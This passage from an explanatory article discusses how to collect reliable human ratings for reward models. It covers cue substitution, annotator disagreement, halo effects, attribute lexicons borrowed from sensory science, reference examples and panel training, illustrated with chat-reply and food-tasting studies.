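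The researchers designed seven of their 12 text features as proxies for the seven attributes. For example, they counted numbers and capitalised words as a proxy for "factual and informative", and phrases expressing caution as a proxy for "safe". The survey had not mentioned the other five, which included length and formatting.

The best proxy was similarity between the response and the prompt. Each standard deviation of similarity was associated with 3.69 extra rating points, well below the figure for length. The corresponding figures were 1.93 for lists and headings, only 0.05 for cautious phrases, and −2.14 for refusals or disclaimers. Together, the 12 features raised the share of variation in ratings explained by the statistical model from 19.5% to 25.6%, so most of what people responded to was not among them.

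Most proxies also failed to match what people perceived. Responses with more numbers and names did not seem noticeably more factual to participants (a standardised association of 0.01), and responses with more cautious phrases did not seem safer (−0.01). The associations for coherence (0.09) and the mention of several viewpoints (0.08) were slightly stronger. Length was associated with perceived factuality (0.09) as strongly as any proxy was with its own attribute.

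Chen and colleagues then asked whether people who gave an attribute a high priority also rewarded it more in their ratings. The answer depended on how they measured the attribute. When they used the text proxies, stated priorities made no difference on average (0.00 rating points, standard error 0.09). When they instead scored each model by how strong other participants had perceived it to be on that attribute, each standard deviation of priority went with 0.85 extra points per standard deviation of the attribute (standard error 0.23). A third measure, which combined all 12 text features according to how well they predicted people's perceptions, gave 0.33. A developer who had checked only the text proxies would therefore have wrongly concluded that people's stated priorities were unrelated to their ratings.

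Participants' priorities among the seven abstract attributes also did not show how much weight they gave to length, but their concrete requests did. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more.

The reasons people gave for their choices were closely related to the attributes they said they had perceived, but hardly at all to the measured features. Asking assessors to explain their choices is therefore a poor way to find out which cues they used. Someone who chose the longer response will often say, sincerely and perhaps correctly, that it was more informative.

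All these results are associations, because nobody changed the length of a response while keeping its content fixed. Participants rated attributes only for their favourite response and after the whole conversation, when they may have been justifying a choice they had already made. The models date from 2023 and their answers were short, with a median of 57 words.

**Checking for a substituted cue.** The emulsion study suggests that the best test for human assessors is to hold the suspected cue constant. In the illustration, assessors could compare pairs of replies with the same length and number of contractions. If they can no longer agree on which reply is more natural, they were probably relying on those cues. But they may also disagree because the replies are otherwise too similar, so it helps to include pairs that clearly differ in other ways.

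*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a related test that measures how much one attribute affects a reward model's score. A language model rewrites a response to change the attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back, and the test compares the rewards for the two rewrites. It doesn't use the original response in the comparison because the rewriter also changes other things, such as correcting typos. Both rewrites include such changes, so their effects should largely cancel out.

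They tried this on film reviews, adding typos only to those that began with a vowel. A comparison of average rewards wrongly suggested that an opening vowel lowered the reward, and so did a single rewrite. The double rewrite correctly showed almost no effect. On several leading reward models, it showed much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison did, so part of the well-known bias towards long answers may come from how researchers measured it. The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions. It would also work poorly where the cue and the attribute are hard to separate even in principle, as with detail and length.

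### Different weights

Assessors may perceive the same things in two replies and still choose differently because they care about different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the SpeechJudge team) made an early attempt to measure how often this happens. They used individual annotations from two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, in which several people had judged each pair of responses. After they set aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs.

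The researchers read 100 disagreements from each dataset to develop a list of causes, then labelled 50 new ones from each. A disagreement could have more than one cause:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the response should be | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
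| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| How technical the response should be | 10% | 10% |

MultiPref also had many disagreements about refusals, partly because it included prompts designed to provoke refusals. The samples are small, and the researchers agreed only moderately on the labels (kappa just under 0.6). Still, most of the disagreements were about style or the meaning of the request, and few seemed to come from carelessness.

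Standard training treats all of this as noise. Suppose that 70% of the assessors in the illustration mildly like a warm tone, and pick the warmer Reply A over Reply B 75% of the time. The other 30% find it unprofessional and pick A only 2% of the time. In the pooled data, A wins

0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 53.1%

of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices gives A a score 0.12 higher than B. It predicts a near tie, which describes neither group, since one has a clear preference for A and the other almost always rejects it.

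The model has also lost the strength of the preferences. If a separate model were fitted to each group, A would score 1.10 higher than B in the first group, and B would score 3.89 higher than A in the second. Averaged across the groups, weighted by their size, B scores 0.40 higher. If the two groups' scores are comparable, which requires their choices to be equally noisy, B gives more satisfaction overall. But a company that trains its assistant on the pooled scores will push it towards A.

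More data wouldn't correct this. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the Bradley-Terry model converges on a ranking by average share of wins rather than average satisfaction, however many choices it is trained on. In their simulations, its error fell at first and then levelled off. They propose recording how long each person takes to choose, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Their estimator uses these times to recover the average strength of preference, and its error kept falling in the simulations. On real data from 98 people choosing between money now and more money later, both methods came close to the right answer, with similarities of about 0.994 and 0.998 (1 is perfect). So the distortion may be small in practice when people differ only moderately.

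Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on their two datasets gave divisive pairs of responses nearly as large a gap in scores as pairs on which annotators agreed. The size of the gap was slightly worse than guessing at identifying the divisive pairs (0.44 to 0.49 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5). Training models to predict a spread of scores for each response, instead of a single score, raised this to between 0.58 and 0.65. The models were small by current standards, but the cause is the single-score training objective, which cannot represent disagreement separately from a near tie.

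Two patterns are good signs that assessors weigh qualities differently. The first is that each assessor makes the same choice when shown a pair again, but different assessors keep contradicting one another. Careless assessors would also contradict themselves. The second is that assessors agree on which reply is warmer and which is more specific, but not on which is better.

Both checks require knowing who made each choice. If the choices are anonymous and each person contributes only one, the pooled data can't reveal the groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies the alternative of asking the same person for repeated comparisons.

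Even when each choice is linked to the person who made it, a few choices per person are not enough to estimate individual weights. In PRISM, people varied considerably in the weight they gave to length (average 0.23, standard deviation 0.17). If the weights follow a normal curve, about one person in eleven preferred shorter responses, other things being equal. But when Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated (average correlation 0.02). The most useful personal information improved predictions of people's choices by only 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points for a better model of what people have in common.

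### Halo

A halo effect makes an assessor's scores for different attributes less independent than they look. *Effect of Serving Plate Types and Color Cues on Liking*, a study of tortilla chips, describes it as a common error among untrained panellists. It can distort more scores than cue substitution does. An assessor who judges fat by thickness gets one attribute wrong in a predictable way, but an assessor influenced by a halo may raise every score for a reply because it made a good first impression.

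The usual warning sign of a halo is a high correlation between attributes that have no obvious connection. In a study of grape juice, *Novel Modelling Approaches to Characterize and Quantify Carryover Effects on Sensory Acceptability*, liking for the colour correlated at 0.74 with liking for the taste, which correlated at 0.96 with overall liking. Such correlations are a reason to look further, but they don't prove a halo, because a carefully made juice may have both a better colour and a better taste.

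The same ambiguity affects the human evaluation in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. The annotators chose the better story and also compared the stories on six criteria, including originality, plot and coherence. The trained model won between 61.5% and 66.5% of the comparisons on each criterion. Training on 13 criteria may have improved all aspects of the stories by similar amounts, or the annotators may have decided which story they preferred and then answered the other questions to match.

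An experiment can separate these explanations. *Body Odor Based Personality Judgments* describes a pilot study that tested whether people judge personality traits independently when they rate several from one odour sample. In the study, 28 women rated all four traits of each sample on a single sheet. Another 28 used a separate sheet for each trait, rating every sample for neuroticism, then every sample for extraversion, and so on. The same design would work for chat replies. If warmth and specificity correlate much more strongly when assessors score them together than in separate rounds, a halo produced the difference.

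A stricter test is to edit a reply so that only one attribute changes. Adding the delivery date, for example, should raise the reply's score for specificity but not for grammar. If the grammar score rises too, there is a halo effect.

Replacing people with judge models doesn't remove the problem. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) tested whether the attractiveness of a person in a picture influenced how three multimodal models judged other traits, such as trustworthiness. Attractiveness significantly raised the judgements of the three models in 28, 32 and 33 of the 33 scenarios, respectively.

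### Which causes separate attribute scores can cure

Scoring attributes separately, or decomposition, directly addresses dilution because each answer concerns only one attribute. The remaining drawback is that it requires more questions.

When assessors disagree because they weight qualities differently, scoring each quality separately solves part of the problem. Assessors who disagree about which chat reply is better may agree about which is warmer, in which case the reward model gets consistent labels for warmth. They still disagree about how much warmth should count, but the developer can now see that disagreement and choose the weight, or let users choose it. If the disagreement came from an ambiguous request, it is better to clarify the request, because splitting the score won't help two assessors who have different ideas of what the customer was asking for.

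Splitting a holistic label into separate attributes doesn't prevent cue substitution, and can make it harder to notice. The assessors in the emulsion study were asked about a single, well-defined attribute and answered consistently, but they were judging something other than fat. The remedy is to include samples in which the cue and the attribute don't match, such as a stiff reply full of contractions, or to choose an attribute closer to what people can perceive.

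Replacing a holistic label with attribute scores also doesn't remove the halo effect if assessors fill in all the scores at once. Ten scores influenced by one overall impression look like ten pieces of evidence, which makes them more misleading than a holistic label, which is presented only as an overall impression. Scoring each attribute in a separate round should help, but it requires many more judgments. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in judge models, used a separate query for each of 87 attributes and repeated each query with the two responses in the opposite order. This took 182.7 million queries, a number feasible only with automated judges.

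Decomposition can also introduce errors. *Effects of Visual Priming on Taste-Odor Interaction* warns that people who can rate only a few attributes may perceive differences that none of the scales can express. An assessor who finds a chat reply evasive, but has scales only for warmth and wording, may well lower the warmth score instead. Attribute questions can also influence the overall judgement. The tortilla chip study cites research in which asking whether attributes were "just about right" changed how much people said they liked a product, which is why some sensory scientists advise against asking both kinds of question in the same session.

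## Breaking the quality into a lexicon of attributes

Scoring attributes separately helps only if the list includes every important attribute and counts none twice. Sensory scientists have a well-tested procedure for drawing up such a list, which they call a lexicon. In *The Importance of Sensory Lexicons for Research and Development of Food Products*, Suwonsichon (2019) reviews dozens of the resulting lexicons, for foods including kimchi and cat food.

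### From samples to terms

The procedure usually runs in this order:

1. Choose samples that span the whole range of the product.
2. Let trained assessors describe the samples freely.
3. Merge terms that mean the same thing, and drop unsuitable ones.
4. Define each remaining term.
5. Attach a reference example to each term, usually with a score.
6. Score samples that played no part in building the list, to see whether the terms tell them apart.

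The choice of samples limits the lexicon, because assessors can't name a note they have never tasted. Four to 15 samples may be enough to study the effect of one ingredient, but a general lexicon needs more. Suwonsichon suggests treating general lexicons built on 5 to 14 samples as "initial". For example, a lexicon based on seven black walnut cultivars needed a new flavour term, "banana-like", when researchers added three more cultivars. A soy sauce panel agreed on 58 terms using 20 samples that analysts had selected from 116. Even so, a later panel found seven new flavours in seasoning soy sauce, which manufacturers mostly make by a chemical process.

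The most thorough example is the lexicon for brewed coffee that Chambers, Sanchez and colleagues (2016) describe in *Development of a "living" lexicon for descriptive sensory analysis of brewed coffee*. They used 105 coffees from 14 countries, in four sets:

| Set | Coffees | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 from one part of Colombia | Start with a narrow range | 74 terms |
| 2 | 45 commercial coffees, including blends | Broaden the range | 7 more terms, including "papery" and "skunky" |
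| 3 | 27 speciality coffees | Find unusual notes | Most of the other additions, including "jasmine" and "coconut" |
| 4 | 20 from another part of Colombia | Check that the terms separate similar coffees | The panel scored 50 of the final 110 terms |

The panel had only five members, but each had 120 hours of general training and at least 2,000 hours of experience in testing food and drink. The members settled the terms, definitions and references by consensus. The researchers partly guided the description by first proposing terms from earlier studies. For the third set, they asked the panel to put the existing list aside and write down anything new.

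For the final check, six assessors scored each of the 20 coffees three times. They scored every coffee on 35 common terms, ticked any other terms they noticed on a checklist, and scored those too. The terms distinguished the coffees, even though the coffees all came from the same small area. A second laboratory, at Texas A&M University, also validated the lexicon, according to World Coffee Research's *Sensory Lexicon* (2017).

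This kind of check shows that panelists can use the terms to detect small differences, but testing similar coffees is unlikely to reveal a missing term. Chambers and colleagues point out that they tasted few damaged or stale coffees, so the list may lack terms for those faults. They call the lexicon "living" because they expect others to add to it.

This problem is worse for a reward model, because once a company trains its assistant on the model's scores, the assistant will start to write replies unlike any the panel saw. So the samples should come from several versions of the assistant, some of them already trained against a reward model, and the panel should meet again when the replies change.

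Panels don't have to score all 110 terms in every study, which Chambers and colleagues say would be "absurd". To screen more than 800 coffee varieties, a group of experts chose 11 terms, including bitter, fruity and woody. The checklist also helps catch unexpected flavors. If a panel ticks "blueberry" for a blend that doesn't normally taste of it, the developer can look for the ingredient responsible.

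### What makes a usable term

According to Suwonsichon, the terms in a lexicon should be singular, non-redundant and non-hedonic (they shouldn't express liking), and together they should capture all the differences between products.

Each term should be **singular**, meaning that it names one perception. Otherwise, two assessors can give different scores because each is attending to a different part of it. The coffee panel had this problem with "roasted", which they first scored from light to dark, as if it were a colour. But a dark roast has caramelised and burnt notes that a light roast lacks, so its flavour is different, not just stronger. The final lexicon has "roasted" and "dark roast" as separate attributes.

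No term is perfectly singular, though. The same lexicon defines "nutty" as a combination of slightly sweet, brown, woody, oily, musty, astringent and bitter notes, and lists hazelnut, almond and peanut under it. Some branches have three levels, as in the one that runs from fruity to citrus to lemon. A broad term can work if assessors recognise the combination as one thing and don't need to tell its parts apart.

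The attributes should be **non-redundant**. The assessors in the emulsion study used four words for what was mainly a difference in thickness. If a developer added up scores for all four, thickness would get four times its intended weight.

Each term should describe a quality without expressing liking. When a term mixes the two, differences in preference look like measurement error. Chambers and colleagues left out several terms that an earlier coffee lexicon had included because they overlapped with others, were vague or implied that the taste was pleasant.

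Some researchers also drop terms that few assessors use. Ikonić, Županjac and colleagues (2025), in *Rapeseed Protein Isolate as a Sustainable Alternative to Soy Protein*, collected terms for chicken pâté from the literature, had panellists rate only the attributes they noticed, and kept those that at least 30% of the panel selected. In the main test, 25 of 38 attributes differed significantly between four pâtés that varied only in protein and oil, compared with about two expected by chance. The other 13 may still be good terms, since all four pâtés contained the same meat.

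A threshold like this is risky when rare faults matter. A chat reply that begins "Dear CUSTOMER_NAME" is obviously unnatural, but if only one reply in a thousand has this fault, few assessors will use the term for it.

### One word, several constructs

One panel, for example, split "smoky" into more specific attributes but kept the original word. The panel examined smoked sausage, bacon, cheese, fish, barbecue sauce and liquid smoke, among other products. Suwonsichon reports that the resulting lexicon has 14 attributes, including ashy, woody, burnt, acrid, cedar and creosote/tar, as well as "smoky (overall)".

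In *Sensory Characteristics of Various Concentrations of Phenolic Compounds*, Wang and Chambers (2018) used a published lexicon for smokiness to test 19 chemicals that earlier studies had linked to smoked aroma. Their panel found that smokiness came from many attributes together, including pungent, musty, woody, burnt and ashy notes.

A follow-up shows why to keep the overall term. In *Sensory Characteristics of Combinations of Phenolic Compounds Potentially Associated with Smoked Aroma*, Wang, Chambers and Kan (2018) mixed the chemicals in pairs. Some that had not smelled smoky alone often contributed a smoked note when combined, even with another non-smoky chemical. Because the study combined chemicals rather than attribute scores, it doesn't prove that scores for the parts would miss smokiness. But it is a reason to check, as is the beany mixture of two compounds that weren't beany alone.

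**Naturalness and foreign accents.** The word "natural" can cover several constructs, even when every sample comes from a recording of a real person. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026) used English sentences read by 20 Japanese learners and four Americans. They cleaned up the recordings, then made three more versions of each by taking the sound apart and resynthesising it with three different programs. The versions made with WORLD, the oldest program, generally received the lowest ratings.

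The researchers recruited 160 native English speakers and 160 native Japanese speakers, who gave 15,360 ratings on a five-point scale. Each listener received one of four instructions. The table shows how much the instruction changed two gaps in the average ratings. The accent gap is the rating of American speech minus that of Japanese-accented speech, both without resynthesis. The processing gap is the rating of Japanese-accented speech without resynthesis minus its rating after processing with WORLD.

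| Listeners rated how… | Accent gap, English listeners | Accent gap, Japanese listeners | Processing gap, English listeners | Processing gap, Japanese listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural it sounds | 1.53 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| human-like it sounds | 1.06 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| natural it sounds as native speech | 1.45 | 1.40 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| natural it sounds as non-native speech | 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

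When asked about human-likeness instead of naturalness, listeners paid less attention to accent and more to the damage done by the software. When Japanese listeners judged the speech as native speech, their ratings depended almost entirely on accent. Changing a few words in the instructions therefore produced quite different labels for the same recordings. Only 40 listeners from each language group received each instruction, so some of the variation may come from differences between the listeners.

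Onda and colleagues recommend asking about human-likeness because it best separated the resynthesis methods. That is sensible for someone comparing speech software, but a company that wants a voice to pass for a native speaker's would need the question about native speech.

More precise wording didn't completely solve the problem. Under the human-likeness instruction, English listeners still gave recordings of real Japanese speakers, without resynthesis, an average of 2.89, where 2 means "poor" and 3 means "fair". Speakers with weaker accents also tended to get higher ratings under every instruction. A separate scale for accent might help listeners judge sound quality on its own, but the researchers didn't test this.

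The wording also affected how accurate automatic predictors appeared. For Japanese-accented speech, scores from UTMOS, a widely used speech-quality predictor, had a correlation of 0.26 with English listeners' ratings of naturalness and 0.42 with their ratings of human-likeness. Developers have already used such predictors as reward models. Since UTMOS gives lower scores to stronger accents, training on it could push a speech system towards native accents even if no one intended it.

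### A lexicon for chat replies

Suppose the company in the illustration collects pairs of replies to 300 customer messages. Some replies come from human agents and some from different versions of the assistant, and the customers range from cheerful to furious. The company sets 200 of the pairs aside. Six assessors describe the replies in the other 100 pairs in their own words, and a panel leader merges the descriptions. "Canned", "template" and "boilerplate start", for example, become one term. After pruning, the panel settles on four attributes:

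| Attribute | What assessors score | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulaic opening | How easily the first sentence could open a reply to any customer | "It left the depot this morning." | "Thank you for contacting us today." |
| Repetition of the user's words | How much the reply repeats the customer's phrasing without adding anything | "It should arrive tomorrow." | "I understand that you want to know where your parcel is." |
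| Match of register | How close the reply's formality is to that of the customer's message | "We regret to inform you of a delay", in answer to "hey any news??" | "Not yet, sorry!", in answer to the same message |
| Variation in sentence length | How much the sentences differ in length | Sentences of 5 and 6 words | Sentences of 3 and 12 words |

The last row gives the sentence lengths of the two replies from the start of the illustration. Reply B, "We apologise for any inconvenience. Your parcel is currently in transit", has sentences of similar length and a very formulaic opening. Reply A opens with "Sorry about that!", which is also a stock phrase, so it wouldn't get the lowest score for formulaic opening.

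The definitions of three of these attributes don't specify which end of the scale is better. Repeating a customer's words, for example, can sound mechanical, but it can also reassure someone that the agent has understood a complicated problem. Match of register is the closest to a judgment of quality. It stays descriptive because assessors rate only how similar the reply is in formality to the customer's message, so they need to see both.

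The panel should also check that the attributes are distinct by looking for replies that are good on one attribute and poor on another. For example, "Hey! Thanks so much for reaching out!" is a formulaic opening, but it matches the register of a customer who wrote informally. If assessors give it a low score for match of register, they are probably letting their dislike of the opening influence that score.

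Software can measure variation in sentence length directly, so the panel may not need to score it. The measurement still needs a rule for replies with only one sentence, where there is nothing to compare. The simplest rule is to leave the score blank.

The most common word in the free descriptions might well be "robotic". It is a poor attribute because one assessor may use it to mean the stock opening and another the monotonous rhythm. It also overlaps with two terms already on the list, and it is as much an insult as a description.

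To repair the term "robotic", the panel leader can ask everyone who used it to underline the words that gave them that impression. If they underline opening sentences and runs of sentences of equal length, the existing terms cover it and the panel can drop "robotic". If some assessors instead underline a cheerful reply to an angry customer, the panel has found a new attribute, which it might define as "acknowledgement of the customer's mood: how directly the reply refers to what the customer seems to feel". This is narrower than "robotic", and assessors can point to the evidence for their scores. "Warmth" would need similar treatment.

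### Attributes extracted from preference data

A company that already has thousands of holistic choices could use software to look for the attributes behind them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) do this in *What's In My Human Feedback?* using sparse autoencoders. These are neural networks that translate a model's internal representation of a text into a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Many features are specific enough for people to name.

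*What's In My Human Feedback?* found that a small number of human-readable features accounted for most of the preference signal across its seven datasets. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the signal in six datasets. One concept was whether a response had several paragraphs and used headers.

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those annotators express. In the illustration, if both replies in every pair open with an apology, no number of choices will show whether customers mind apologies. Similarly, tasting only fresh coffee can't show whether people mind staleness.

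Features that predict choices well don't necessarily make good attributes. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o named the features of a reward model from the texts that activated them. Some of these features aren't singular. For example, one covers calculations, programming and mathematical reasoning, and another covers privacy, respect and responsible communication. *SparseRM* (2025) lists features that help a reward model judge truthfulness. One is "WRONG, untrue remarks", which makes sense, but another is joking, kidding and pranks. Joking may well be a useful clue that a statement is false, but it doesn't belong in a definition of truthfulness.

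*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses a method closer to a sensory panel. A language model writes reasons for choosing each of two options, then groups the reasons into a few dimensions and describes the two ends of each. It also judges which of two options is higher on each dimension. The researchers then find the direction in a text-embedding space that best matches these judgements.

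They tried this on moral dilemmas, films, wines and responses from language models. The wine dimensions, which included acidity, sweetness and oak influence, look much like a tasting panel's, although the model had learned about wine only from text. The 15 dimensions for language-model responses included conciseness, structure, clarity and depth.

The dimensions for responses overlapped the most. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured independence on a scale where 1 means that a dimension is uncorrelated with the others. The average was between 0.84 and 0.90 in the other three domains but only 0.54 for responses, which means that the other 14 dimensions together explained about 46% of the variation in each one, on average. The 15 dimensions also captured just 6.2% of the variation between responses, compared with 15% to 17% in the other domains. This low share is less worrying than the overlap,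 because responses on different topics differ in many ways unrelated to quality.

The named dimensions helped predict people's choices. After about 20 choices per person, a model restricted to these dimensions was 8.1 percentage points more accurate on moral dilemmas and 6.8 points more accurate on films than a model restricted to the same number of random directions. The researchers didn't run this experiment on language-model responses, where the dimensions were weakest.

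Developers can also start with a list of attributes and test which ones an existing reward model responds to. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) chose 15 attributes, taking some from earlier work and getting others by asking language models. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o rewrote the preferred one to be worse on a single attribute, or the rejected one to be better. The researchers then counted how often the reward model changed its preference.

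One of their three reward models had been trained on data about harmful requests, and on such requests it was the most sensitive to changes in harmlessness. But the test also showed that, oddly, its reward went up when GPT-4o rewrote a response about betting on dog fights to be disrespectful to the user. Two larger models had similar weaknesses.

The list breaks the rule against redundancy because helpfulness, informativeness and relevance overlap. A rewrite that makes a response less relevant will usually make it less helpful too, so we can't credit a change in preference to one attribute with much confidence. Unlike RATE's double rewrite, this method also doesn't cancel out the rewriter's side effects.

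Extraction can reveal what people rewarded, which may differ from the quality a panel defined for them to judge. If the assessors in the illustration judged naturalness by length, the software will identify length as the feature they rewarded. This makes extraction a useful check on a human lexicon. If a feature still predicts people's choices after accounting for the attribute scores, it is either an attribute missing from the lexicon or a cue people used in place of one, and someone has to read examples to find out which.

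### Testing whether the list is complete

A lexicon is complete enough if its attribute scores can predict people's overall judgements of new samples. In the illustration, the company tests this on the 200 pairs it set aside. One group of assessors picks the more natural reply in each pair, and a different group scores the four attributes. The company estimates each attribute's weight from the original 100 pairs, then uses these weights to predict the first group's choices.

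Suppose the predictions match the first group's majority choice in 75% of the pairs. To learn how predictable those choices are, the company asks a third group for overall choices. If their majority matches the first group's 85% of the time, the attributes have recovered (75 − 50) / (85 − 50), or about 71%, of the achievable improvement over guessing. With only 200 pairs, the 75% is uncertain by about six points either way.

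In speech, the SpeechCritic project recovered 93.0% of overall preferences from scores on five dimensions. A high figure is more convincing when different people provide the attribute scores and the overall judgements. If the same people give both, a halo effect could make even a poor list of attributes look complete.

The pairs where the attributes fail to predict the preferred reply are the best guide to which attributes are missing. For example, the preferred reply in many of these pairs might give a delivery date. The panel had left specificity out because they considered it part of helpfulness, but their colleagues evidently count it towards naturalness. The company can add specificity to the list or change the overall question, depending on what it wants to measure. It needs new pairs for the next test because the old ones have influenced the list.

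Sometimes the list of attributes is complete but the formula for combining them is wrong. A stock opening might matter only when the rest of the reply is stiff too, and a weighted sum can't represent that. A more flexible model is worth trying before adding more attributes.

Food chemists use a similar test when they rebuild an aroma from its ingredients. In *Identification of the Key Aroma Compounds in Condensed Hardwood Smoke*, a panel compared real smoke condensate with a mixture of 27 compounds and found no significant difference on any of eight attributes, including smoky, ashy and pungent. That suggests the 27 compounds are sufficient for those attributes. But the panel would not have recorded a difference in anything that wasn't on the list, so scoring only those attributes can't show that the list is complete. To test that, the panel would need to answer an overall question, such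 as whether the two samples smell the same.

**When to keep the quality whole.** If people agree on the overall judgement but the attribute scores can't predict it, the developer should keep the overall question alongside the separate scores. The coffee lexicon has several terms for the whole impression, including "balance", which describes how far the individual notes blend together, and "fidelity", which is the coffee's "believability as coffee" in a stated context, such as a full-bodied coffee with peach notes. Fidelity is very close to naturalness, and the panel scores it only when someone has specified the context.

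Overall terms need checking too. The panel gave three reference coffees scores of 11, 8 and 7 for fidelity, and the same scores for fullness. The two terms have different definitions, but assessors can't learn to tell them apart from these references.

In other cases, splitting the quality isn't worthwhile. If assessors agree no better on the parts than on the whole, separate scores add work without making the labels more reliable. A developer who needs only the overall verdict can still rely on a holistic choice, provided the instructions specify what "natural" means.

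## Setting reference examples and training assessors

Assessors who agree on the definition of an attribute can still disagree about how much of it deserves a high score. In the illustration, two assessors could agree that a formulaic opening is one that would suit any customer, yet one might give "Sorry about that!" a 1 and the other a 3. Sensory scientists deal with this by setting reference examples, samples that everyone on the panel knows, and having assessors practise until they all use them in the same way.

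Without references, scoring habits differ widely. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares two ways of collecting judgements of aesthetic quality. On a five-point scale, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator used the end points for 10% of scores and another for 81%. If different people score different replies, a reward model trained on such data partly learns who scored each one. The annotators agreed more when they chose between two items, but some never declared a tie, while others did so for up to a quarter of the pairs.

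### References for meaning and for intensity

A reference can show what a word means or how strong a sensation a given score represents. To teach wine novices the meaning of "astringent", a drying, puckering feeling, Mihnea, Aleixandre-Tudó and colleagues (2018), in *Basic In-Mouth Attribute Evaluation*, had them taste solutions of aluminium sulphate and of tannins. People often confuse astringency with sourness or bitterness, so the novices also tasted separate solutions for those.

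A reference for intensity needs a number. In *Responsive Sensory Evaluation to Develop Flexible Taste-Masked Paediatric Primaquine Tablets against Malaria*, a solution with 0.108 grams of quinine hydrochloride per litre has a bitterness of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. An assessor who finds a tablet slightly more bitter than that solution can give the tablet a 7.

The intensity score given to a reference is a convention. In a café latte study by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Effects of Cognitive Style and Evaluation Context on Hedonic and Sensory Perception*, the panel chose references for the attributes and discussed their intensities until everyone agreed. Another panel might have settled on different scores. Scores from different months are comparable only if the references stay the same.

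One reference is sometimes not enough to show what a term means. The wine panel in *Influence of Region on Sensory and Chemical Profiles of Pennsylvania Grüner Veltliner* used two references each for "citrus", "other fruit" and "sour". An assessor who had smelled only lemon might think that "citrus" means lemon.

The same could happen with chat replies. "Thank you for contacting us today" is formulaic, but it is also polite, so an assessor who sees only this example may start scoring politeness. The panel leader can add "We have received your message", which is formulaic but not especially polite. A counterexample such as "Thank you for the photo of the cracked lid" also helps, because it is polite but would suit very few customers.

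### Choosing a scale

Yes/no questions suit attributes that are either present or absent, such as a placeholder that the software failed to fill in. They also work better when assessors can't tell degrees apart, as with the linguists who judged synthetic speech. Sensory scientists often give consumers a list of terms and ask them to tick all that apply. A single tick shows little about how strong an attribute is, so researchers use the share of people who ticked the term. This requires many people, and Darıcı (2026), in *Exploring The Sensory and Aroma Characteristics of Rakı*, a study of the Turkish aniseed spirit, gives a minimum of 80.

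A scale with a few ordered levels works when someone can describe the difference between neighbouring levels in words. *ProcessPrefBench* (2026), a test of whether AI systems apply what they know about a user's preferences, uses three levels. An answer scores 0 if the preference is absent or contradicted, 1 if the answer follows it only nominally or cosmetically, and 2 if the preference changes the answer's reasoning, organisation, conclusion or delivery.

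The annotator guidelines in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) combine both formats. They describe each level of the 0-to-4 scales and, for some attributes, add yes/no boxes for specific faults, such as "contains repetitions". They also include scored examples, which serve as intensity references. In one, a user asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments. The answer "No" gets 0 for verbosity, and "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 2.

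Darıcı's panel marked points on a 15-centimetre line running from "low" to "high". Lines suit attributes that vary gradually, but the extra precision is real only if assessors can reproduce their marks. The 15-point Spectrum scale, divided into tenths, has 151 possible scores, and few untrained people could explain the difference between a 7.3 and a 7.4.

"Formulaic opening" suits ordered levels, because one can ask how many customers a sentence would fit. Suppose a customer has written "Where's my parcel?" The company's scale might look like this:

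| Score | The first sentence would suit… | Reference example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only customers whose parcels have the same status | "It left the depot this morning." |
| 1 | Customers whose parcels are late | "Your parcel is running late." |
| 2 | Anyone asking about a delivery | "I've just checked the tracking." |
| 3 | Anyone with a problem | "Sorry about that!" |
| 4 | Any customer at all | "Thank you for contacting us today." |

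On this scale, Reply A and Reply B both get a 3. "We apologise for any inconvenience" sounds stiffer than "Sorry about that!", but it would suit the same customers. An assessor who dislikes the stiffness should record it under match of register.

The scale still needs rules for awkward cases. Assessors should skip a greeting such as "Hi Sam" and score the sentence after it. They should also ignore names and order numbers, because software can insert those into a template. "Thank you for your message about order 4471" therefore gets a 4.

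### Selecting and training a panel

The International Organization for Standardization's standard 8586 (ISO, 2023) sets out the usual procedure for selecting and training assessors. Candidates start as naive assessors, who meet no particular criterion. They become screened assessors after sensory tests, and trained assessors after training and validation. Some become experts through further training.

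Company staff can serve on the panel, but ISO advises against choosing people who are too involved with the product. In the illustration, this excludes the assistant's developers. The panel leader chooses the tests and decides how much to tell the assessors, so the leader can withhold which version of the assistant wrote a reply.

**Screening.** The American National Standards Institute's summary of *ISO 8586:2023* lists tests for impairments, sensory acuity and the ability to describe what one perceives. Selection depends more on candidates' potential than on their current performance.

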